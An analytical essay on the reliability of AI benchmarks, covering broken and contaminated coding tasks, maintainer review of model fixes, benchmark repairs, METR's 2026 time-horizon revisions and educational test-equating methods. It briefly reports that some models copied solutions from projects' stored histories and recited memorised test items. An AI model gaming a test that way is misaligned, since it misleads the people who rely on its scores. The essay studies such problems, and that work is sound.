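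With about 30% of tasks broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so a broken task isn't necessarily impossible, and some of the faults must raise scores. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. By then Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

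### Estimating what exposure adds to a score

One way to estimate the effect of contamination is to write new items of the same kind as the benchmark's and see how far scores fall. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, a new version of the school arithmetic test GSM8K. More recently, MaxxBench changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a local rerun of both versions in the same harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

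We can't attribute all of these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points to contamination, because the modified tasks may be harder, and a model can be over-tuned to a style of task without having seen the test items. For a trend, it matters whether newer models lose more than older ones, because a twin that lowers every model's score by 13 points only lowers the line. These two models can't show this, because they are of similar age and the 2.5-point difference between their drops could easily be due to chance with 89 tasks. Measuring the drift would require running the same twin on several generations of models.

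*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two model generations by how often they state grading rules that exist only in hidden tests. It repeats a check by Schaeffer and Räuker, who had reported that Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated such rules from Terminal-Bench, while its predecessor never did. In the repeat, an AI judge found apparent hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi-K3. When the model had to list its instructions, the figures were 34 and 6 of 66 tasks. In a task that asked for four-part harmony, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions gave none. A capable model might guess some of these rules, since vocal ranges follow convention. But Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept applying the old one. This is good evidence that exposure rose from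 one version to the next, though it doesn't show how many points the newer model gained from it.

A second approach is to identify the leaked items and rescore the model without them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model received solved examples and a question, and kept writing after it had answered. An item counted as leaked if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer without having been shown them. The baseline leak rate was low for two of the four models, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of the programming test HumanEval and reproduced a typo from the original.

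The Anti-Hack score counts every leaked item as wrong. On average over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost 16.6 points under this rescoring and fell from first place to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, while the other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, lost 1.5 and 1.3.

Marking leaked items wrong underestimates ability, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that didn't leak gives the model's score on those items alone.

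| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (%) | Items leaked | Published score | Anti-Hack score | Score on items that did not leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | about 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

ERNIE scored almost as well on the items it didn't recite as on the whole test. If it had never seen those items, contamination added at most 5 points on these three tests, while the Anti-Hack score subtracts 74 to 96. But a model that trained on four-fifths of a test probably trained on the rest too, even if it couldn't repeat it word for word. The recitation test therefore shows that ERNIE saw the test, but seeing it could have raised the score by anything from a few points to most of the total.

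Differences in contamination between developers also affect trend lines because forecasters often plot only the best score at each date. If one developer's model gains 5 points from leaked items and a rival's gains none, the first is more likely to set the record, so a line through the records tends to include the most contaminated models.

Testers can also compare a model's results on items from before and after the end of its training data. Half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks date from 2020 or earlier, so current models have had years of exposure to them. Brand and Denain mention one such comparison, on a visual version of SWE-bench, in which the model did better on the newer tasks, the opposite of what contamination would cause. The sample was very small, and the newer tasks may have been easier. Differences in difficulty are a general weakness of the method, because testers can't separate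 the effect of a task's date from that of its difficulty without a model that has seen neither group.

A gap between public and private scores can also reflect differences in difficulty. SWE-bench Pro includes tasks from commercial code that Scale AI keeps secret. According to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both leaderboards in September 2026, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. Difficulty may explain some or all of the 10-point gap, since Scale AI had already found the commercial tasks harder at launch. The change in the gap over successive models is a better measure of contamination, as with METR's private and public tasks.

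Finally, analysts can compare a benchmark with others. If scores on one test climb after its release faster than expected from scores on other tests, something specific to that test is probably raising them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for contamination. It resembles the climatologists' comparison with neighbouring stations and has the same weakness, since it can't detect contamination that affects all the tests equally.

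### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

A model that has never seen the answer can still pass a test with a poor solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the SWE-bench Verified tests by writing plausible but wrong fixes that the existing tests accept, then adding tests that catch them. This strengthened 251 of the 500 tasks, and the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submitted fixes, or about one in five. The five leading agents lost 14.56 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct the leaderboard. Some of the new tests may be too strict, as OpenAI's audit found some of the old ones were.

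In a study published in March 2026, METR instead had four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) review fixes for three of the 12 SWE-bench Verified projects. The study covered 95 tasks and included fixes from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, along with the original human fixes. METR took the models' fixes from Epoch AI's runs, which predate the harness upgrade, and didn't tell the maintainers which fixes came from AI.

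The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that 100% means "as good as the human fixes". After this adjustment, the merge rate was still on average 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the model fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, and others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The models got one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't present this result as a limit on their ability.

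It is less clear whether the gap widened over successive models.

| Analysis | Average gap (points) | Widening of the gap (points per year) | Standard error of the widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to human fixes | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Unadjusted merge rate | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn tasks only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx tasks only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
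| pytest tasks only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The main estimate is 1.7 times its standard error, so it is significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level. The gap between test scores and merge rates widens less when GPT-5, the only model that was not the best at its release, is left out, and it narrows on the scikit-learn tasks. METR calls this only weak evidence that merge rates improve more slowly than test scores. The unadjusted figures look stronger partly because they count maintainers' rejections of human-quality work as model failures, and this effect grows as the models improve.

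METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions, a gap of 2.6 doublings. For the five models in order of release, the gap was about 1.0, 2.4, 3.1, 4.3 and 2.6 doublings. The gap seems to grow and then shrink, but most SWE-bench tasks are short, so the horizons rely on extrapolation. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to +2 months, which is far too wide to tell whether the test-based trend is too fast.

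In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed a few fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI found far more such tasks, but it was checking a quarter of the benchmark that it had chosen because o3 kept failing those tasks. METR's small sample wasn't random either, so the rate of faulty tests across the whole benchmark remains uncertain.

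### Repaired benchmarks and their old scores

Repairing a benchmark keeps faulty items out of future results but breaks the series unless someone rescores the old models. Epoch AI has partly done this rescoring for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure rose to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, even a perfect model could have scored at most 58% on the old version.

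Scores on FrontierMath rose after the repair, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's announcement as copied in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI has kept the old version available and has added new scores for a selection of notable models. The other old scores can be compared with the new ones only through a conversion estimated from the models scored on both versions. That conversion has to allow for strong models gaining more from the repair than weak ones.

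A new version can also raise the standard, which shifts scores even less uniformly. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the second version of Cognition's coding benchmark, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Maintainers grade each result by whether they would merge it, and Cognition published scores on both versions for six models. Claude Opus 5.5 fell 9.1 points, from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell 26.1 points, from 50.0% to 23.9%. The gap between them grew from 4.6 points to 21.6, although neither model had changed.

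Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has been repaired more than once. Scale Labs, which made it with CAIS, first removed questions that AI models could answer by searching the web and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. The makers later released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE-Diamond in the current index and the original HLE among the legacy tests. Few of the models in Raschka's gallery had a score on the current index in early November, so most older models probably had no HLE-Diamond score there.

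Both versions remain in use. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, while *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the original exam, with tools. The best score on the original in early 2025 was 8%. A line from that 8% to the 68% would include the effect of the repair, and the size of that effect is unknown without scores for the same models on both versions.

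## What happened when METR changed its task suite?

In 2026, METR changed the tasks behind its time-horizon series twice and corrected its statistics once. It logged the dates and published its data and code, which allowed several other researchers to recalculate the results. With their work, we can compare each change's effect on individual readings with its effect on the trend.

### From test results to a time horizon

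Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. People with relevant expertise attempt each task against the clock. METR averages the logarithms of the successful times (a geometric mean) to get the task's length, *t*. Each model then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)

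Here *p* is the model's chance of success, so the left side is the logarithm of its odds. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. At 80% reliability the odds are 4 to 1, so the same curve gives a horizon of *h*/4^(1/*β*).

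Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours and a *β* of roughly 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks, 66% on 4-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer, so a small difference in it changes the horizon a lot. If the model solved 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would be almost 17 hours.

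The number of separate tasks matters more than the number of attempts at each one. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that a model would get the same result on every attempt at about 60% of the tasks if repeated attempts were independent. The actual figure is 83%, so a sixth or eighth attempt at a task adds little information. Similar tasks also overlap in what they measure, so METR weights each one by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

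### January 2026: more long tasks

The original suite had about 170 tasks, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of them took people 8 hours or less. By the end of 2025 the best models were close to that limit. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about 3.5 doublings. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

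Version 1.1 came out later that month with 228 tasks. METR also removed some faulty tasks and moved its testing to new infrastructure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In its announcement, METR (2026) acknowledged that the new pool slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, because it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. A time horizon describes success on a particular mix of tasks, so even perfect measurements would differ between the two versions.

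METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, so this overlap group has readings from both suites. The difference between a model's two readings is less noisy than either reading alone because many tasks appear in both suites. The other 19 models had only their old readings. A trend line through all 33 models therefore has a break unless the new suite would have left those 19 readings unchanged or somebody corrects for the shift.

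*METR Time Horizons and External Capability Evaluation* reports a doubling time of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for version 1.1. The usual figure for version 1.0 was 7 months, but it covers 2019 to 2025, while the 4.3 months covers only models since 2023. Most of the gap could come from this difference in period. A better comparison is with METR's original report, which said that the pace since 2024 might be one doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. The version 1.1 figure falls inside that range.

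### March 2026: a mistake in the curve fitting

On 3 March METR corrected an error in its statistical model. The fitting program had been subtracting a penalty proportional to *β*² from the score it maximised. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it made every curve slightly too flat.

Alexander Barry of METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) that the penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The penalty flattens the curve, but the curve still has to pass near the bulk of the data, so it pivots there. For example, if most of the evidence concerns tasks of about 30 minutes, making *β* too small raises horizons that are longer than 30 minutes and lowers those that are shorter.

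| Success on 30-minute tasks | Horizon with the correct curve | Horizon with the flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 8 hours | 9 hours 15 minutes |

The strong model gains 16% and the weak one loses 14%. On a logarithmic chart the distance between them grows from 8 doublings to 8.4, so in this example the error also steepens the trend by about 5%.

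The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, and changed earlier models' horizons less. Opus 4.6, which METR had added to the chart at about 14 hours on 20 February, dropped to 11 hours 59 minutes. Anyone who had copied the chart in February and added later models to it would have kept the inflated figure. The long-run trend changed much less, because Opus 4.6's horizon is about 7.5 doublings above GPT-4's 4 minutes, and 0.32 doublings is 4% of that distance.

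### Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

Barry then asked which other reasonable choices would change the results. He focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the right-hand side of its curve.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | – |
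| Every task under 15 minutes treated as solved | about 9 h | −0.4 |
| Same *β* for every model | a little over 8 h | −0.5 |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min | −1.2 |

Surprisingly, giving the model more successes in the check on short tasks lowered its horizon by 3 hours. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. The fitting method penalizes these failures heavily, and one failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as much penalty as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which increases the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Opus 4.6's measured horizon thus depended partly on how it did on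 tasks that take people a few minutes.

Barry tried several curves that are less sensitive to such failures, and they lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. He then left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the missing results. A curve with the same *β* for every model predicted best, probably because METR has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each one. With that curve, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 30% below the published figure.

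METR keeps 194 of the 228 tasks secret, so one check for contamination is to leave out the 34 public ones. This moved most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, in either direction, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

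Leaked answers would produce this pattern, but Barry doubts that explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. These tasks involve making code run faster or a model learn better, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at that kind of work elsewhere too. Barry thinks the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Under either explanation, the horizon is hard to read precisely, since five of the 228 tasks moved it by 0.7 doublings.

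Barry is least sure about errors in the human times. He compared different people's times on the same task, and researchers' advance guesses with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual timings fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of guesses within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful timings narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.7.

Random errors in the human times still bias the results for the strongest models. The longest time estimates tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. Barry tried two corrections. One treats every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds extra random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no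 error. SIMEX lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5.

The SIMEX figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated beyond the data. Adding as much error as the times already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry says he can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

All the estimates in the table lie within the published 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest is barely inside it. They are also all below the published figure. Random noise would have put some above it, so METR's standard method probably overestimates somewhat for models near the limit of the suite.

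### May 2026: the suite runs out

METR warned about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The problem had been growing for months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite estimated to take more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60.

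Mythos Preview was the last point on the chart for half a year. METR published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It says in general that its capacity is limited and that nobody should treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Any trend line that continues through 2026 therefore has to span a gap that begins where the old suite was least reliable.

### Does an hour mean the same at every length?

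Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes by replacing ln *t* in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. They required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer, and that the curve be the same for every model. Barry and Kwa had considered flexible curves before, but Barry's version fitted a separate curve to each model and predicted no better than the simple formula. Using one curve for all the models gave Nguyen and Fithian much more data to fit it with.

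Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rose in nearly a straight line. The correction mattered most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, all from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models.

A flat stretch makes progress look faster on the chart. If difficulty rises by *s* units for each doubling of human time, and a model's ability rises by *g* units a year, its horizon grows by *g*/*s* doublings a year. If ability grows by a steady 2 units a year, the horizon doubles twice a year where *s* is 1 and four times a year where *s* is ½, although the models are improving at the same rate in both cases.

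Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability directly with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one for difficulty. They then rescaled the abilities to fit METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's points, with an *R*² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons matched METR's points less closely.

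This result means that METR's trend tracks a consistent measure of ability on these tasks and is largely unaffected by the flat stretch. But for the models in the flat stretch, METR's figure in minutes is a poor estimate of the human time they can match. Nguyen and Fithian say that such an estimate shouldn't be called a time horizon if difficulty really does bend.

They see no reason why longer tasks should follow a straight line either, and Cotra gives a reason to expect a bend. She argues that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide between people, but a month-long software project often splits into smaller pieces. METR excludes tasks that people can trivially split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. But Cotra doubts that many human projects are intrinsically long. If she is right, difficulty rises slowly beyond a few weeks of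 work, and the horizon could rise sharply even if models keep improving at the same speed. Cotra reports a METR colleague's proposal to measure task length by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

### November 2026: a second suite

On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues released METR's second set of time-horizon tasks, TH2, and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months across the old and new suites. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker on work that needs judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

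Results from the two suites can share a chart because both are measured in human time. On an ordinary benchmark, 60% on the old version and 60% on the new one are different quantities, and comparing them requires a conversion. A time horizon is already in hours, so a 4-hour horizon from the old tasks and a 40-hour horizon from the new ones can go on the same axis. Even with matching units, the change of suite adds an inhomogeneity unless the human times are equally accurate in both suites and a doubling of human time adds the same difficulty in both.

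Testing the same models on both suites would reveal a simple shift between them. If the new tasks gave a model a time horizon of 8 hours where the old ones gave it 4, the new readings would be one doubling higher than the old ones. But this comparison works only for models within the range of both suites. It can't show whether an hour means the same at 100 hours as at 10, because the old suite has no tasks that long.

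Comparing the 3.6 months with the original 7 months also doesn't show what TH2 changed, because the newest models and the longest tasks entered the data together, and the slope depends on both.

### Fragile levels, sturdier slopes

Nine days after the release, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis of how errors in the human times affect the models' horizons. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty where only a few people had timed a task, for failed human attempts, and for tasks that no person had completed. The confidence intervals for the horizons grew 14% wider. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone giving up after 5 hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.

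Yet neither this shift nor the 2.3-fold shift from a systematic error in the human times changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The failed attempts raised horizons by between 0.36 and 0.56 doublings, which helps explain why. Even if the smallest increase had applied to the first model in the record and the largest to the last, the total rise between them would have grown by only 0.2 doublings.

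Kwa made the same case in January. The choice of average can change the levels, since the arithmetic mean of the human times is about 25% higher than the geometric mean. But the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and an error has to grow a great deal over that range to change the trend much. For example, he says it doesn't matter whether the horizon of GPT-2, the weakest model in the series, is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds.

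That claim is roughly right but a little too strong. The two figures differ by 2.6 doublings. A straight line from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025 gives a doubling time of 5.4 months with the lower figure and 6.5 months with the higher one. A sixfold error therefore changes the growth rate by about a fifth if only those two models determine the line, and by less when all the other models are included.

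The choice of harness could also have changed the trend's slope if it had helped newer models more than older ones, but METR's comparison found no clear advantage for commercial harnesses.

### The tasks that nobody timed

Kwa reports an objection from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its researchers systematically overestimate or underestimate how long those tasks take. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks in the whole suite, or about 66, had no valid human time and relied on an expert's estimate. Cotra confirms that long tasks rely on such estimates more often than short ones.

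This is more serious than random error because it affects models of different ages unequally. The estimate for a model with a 10-minute horizon relies mostly on tasks that people have timed, while the estimate for a model with a 12-hour horizon depends on tasks whose length somebody guessed. Any shared bias in the guesses therefore starts to affect the readings around when models reach long tasks, as a new thermometer affects a weather station's record from the day it is installed.

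Barry's correction for errors in human task times lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 0.65 doublings and leaves models before Opus 4.5 almost unchanged. Its effect on the growth rate depends on how long a period the trend line covers.

| Line from first to last model | Doublings measured | Doubling time as measured | Doubling time with the last model 0.65 doublings lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years | 12 | 7.0 months | 7.4 months |
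| One year | 2.8 | 4.3 months | 5.6 months |

The long-run slope hardly changes, but the one-year slope falls by almost a quarter. The claim that measurement changes affect levels much more than slopes therefore holds for the record since 2019, but much less well for the last year or two, the period forecasters look at to decide whether AI progress is speeding up.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Barry's argument about noisy estimates implies that the longest tasks are shorter than METR thinks, so recent horizons are too high and the recent trend too steep. ErnestScribbler's results suggest the opposite. If people often give up on long tasks, or only the most skilled finish them, the recorded times are too short for a typical expert and recent horizons are too low. These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured how large either is on long tasks.

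The question matters more for TH2 because its tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and long tasks are expensive to time. One safeguard is to look at evidence that doesn't depend on the exact times, such as Opus 4.6 solving 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. That is a strong result whether the tasks take people 8 hours or 12, although it doesn't give a growth rate. To test for the bias, METR would have to pay people to complete a sample of the long tasks and compare their times with the guesses. ErnestScribbler has also asked METR for the data needed to check whether the people who timed the harder tasks were more skilled than the rest.

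## Can old and new tests be put on one scale?

Educational testers faced this problem long before anyone tested AI. An exam board can't keep reusing the same questions, because candidates remember them and pass them on, but universities want this year's scores to mean the same as last year's. Testers solve this by linking, which converts scores from one version of a test to the scale of another.

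Equating is the strictest kind of linking, and it lets testers treat scores from two versions of a test as interchangeable. The College Board equates versions of the SAT, the US college admissions test. According to the National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, equating works when the versions match in content, format, purpose, administration and difficulty, and when the people taking them are comparable. The simplest method matches the average and the spread of scores on the two versions. Suppose similar groups of students average 50 points on the old version, with a standard deviation of 10, and 44 points on the new one, with a standard deviation of 8. A student with 60 points on the new version is two standard deviations above average, so the score converts to 70 on the old version.

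Testers can't easily tell whether the groups are similar. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists the standard designs. One group can take both versions. Testers can also divide a large group at random and give each half one version, so that any difference between the halves' averages comes from the tests. When the groups may differ, as this year's candidates may differ from last year's, both groups also answer a shared set of questions, called an anchor test. If this year's group does better on the shared questions, it is stronger, and the testers allow for that before comparing the two versions.

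In AI the test-takers are models. Rerunning the same models on both versions of a test corresponds to the one-group design, and keeping old tasks in the new version corresponds to an anchor test. METR did both in January 2026. Random division has no counterpart in AI because there are only a few dozen leading models, far too few for chance to even out their differences.

### The reading scores of 1986

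The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests about 100,000 US students aged 9, 13 and 17. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of 17-year-olds fell sharply, those of 9-year-olds fell by less, and those of 13-year-olds rose slightly. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem".

Scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither the states nor the publishers of other reading tests had seen a similar fall. Rothman reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988) that officials searched for mistakes in the statistics, the sampling and the questions. They also considered the Challenger explosion, which had happened on a day of testing. None of this explained the fall. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors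 in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the changes NAEP had made to the assessment since 1984, and no one could tell from the existing data how much those had affected scores.

An outside panel blamed changes to the test, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). The panel noted that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and asked more background questions, which may have hurt weaker readers most. One panellist, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought instead that the fall was real and partly due to schools teaching less phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel of Stanford, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

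To find out why reading scores fell in 1986, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to students in 1988. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), Albert Beaton, Rebecca Zwick and their colleagues concluded that the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986, as Rothman wrote in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). They still found a slight real decline at all three ages, which students had made up by 1988. They admitted that the results "are not fully understood" and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend report.

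Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, attributes much of the false fall to changes in where the questions appeared in the booklets and to the effects of questions on one another. The wording of the old questions was not the problem. NAEP's *Context Effects* adds time pressure as a source of error when testers measure small changes. A passage is harder for a student who reaches it at the end of a booklet with two minutes left. Token limits and harnesses similarly affect the difficulty of an AI test without changing its questions.

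When NAEP changes its procedures, it now typically runs a bridge study, giving the old and new versions of the test at the same time. It did this when it updated its long-term test in 2004, and the two versions differed by only a few points. Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, grades such studies by quality. A bronze study includes a few old questions in the new test, a silver study gives both full tests in the same year, and a gold study gives both tests in two successive assessments, which also shows whether the gap between them is stable. NAEP used a gold study when it moved from paper to computers.

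AI testers can get the same information faster than NAEP, which has to wait two years for a new group of students. They can run both tests on an old model and a new one in the same week.

Ho also criticises charts that show the results of a bronze study as two points, one above the other, in the year of the switch. Ho calls it misleading to imply that moving one line up or down would join it to the other. A simple shift is often not enough because of how testers build their scales.

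### Ability minus difficulty

The Rasch model, which Nguyen and Fithian used to check METR's chart, is the simplest version of item response theory, the method behind many modern tests. Georg Rasch published it in 1960:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *b*

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *θ* the test-taker's ability and *b* the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is 1 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher. METR's time-horizon formula has a similar form, with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task in place of the difficulty.

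The Rasch model lets us compare test-takers on different questions, because question difficulty cancels out. Suppose one AI model solves 88% of a set of equally hard tasks and another solves 73%. Their log-odds of success are about 2 and 1, so the first is 1 unit more able. On a harder set they might solve 50% and 27%, and the difference is again 1.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero. Its unit is also a convention. Some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others, so a more general formula multiplies the difference by a slope, *a*(*θ* − *b*). Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. The Rasch model sets the slope to 1, but if one test has sharper questions than another,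 one unit on the sharper test's scale represents a smaller difference in ability.

When two tests are analysed separately, their scales may differ by a shift and a stretch, and only anchors can show by how much. For example, if models P and Q take both tests and model R takes only the new one, P and Q are the anchors.

| Estimated ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0 | −3 |
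| Model Q | 1 | −1 |
| Model R | – | 1 |

R is 2 units above Q on the new test, so using Q as the only anchor would put R at 3 on the old scale. Adding P as a second anchor corrects this to 2, because P and Q are 2 units apart on the new test but only 1 apart on the old one, which makes a new unit half the size of an old one. One anchor is enough to determine the shift between the scales, but determining the stretch takes at least two. A third would begin to show whether the conversion is linear.

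### Four anchor models on two suites

Time horizons from two test suites can have the same problem, even though both are in hours and minutes. In this invented example, four anchor models were measured on an old suite and a new one.

| Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Difference (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 | 0.26 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 170 | 0.50 |
| 240 | 360 | 0.58 |

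New readings average 0.44 doublings higher than old ones, but the difference grows with the length of the horizon. Multiplying every old reading by 2^0.44, or about 1.36, would therefore not fully correct for it. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the readings has a slope of 1.105, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.105 doublings on the new one. If the models' horizons double every 4.0 months on the old suite, they double every 4.0/1.105 = 3.6 months on the new one.

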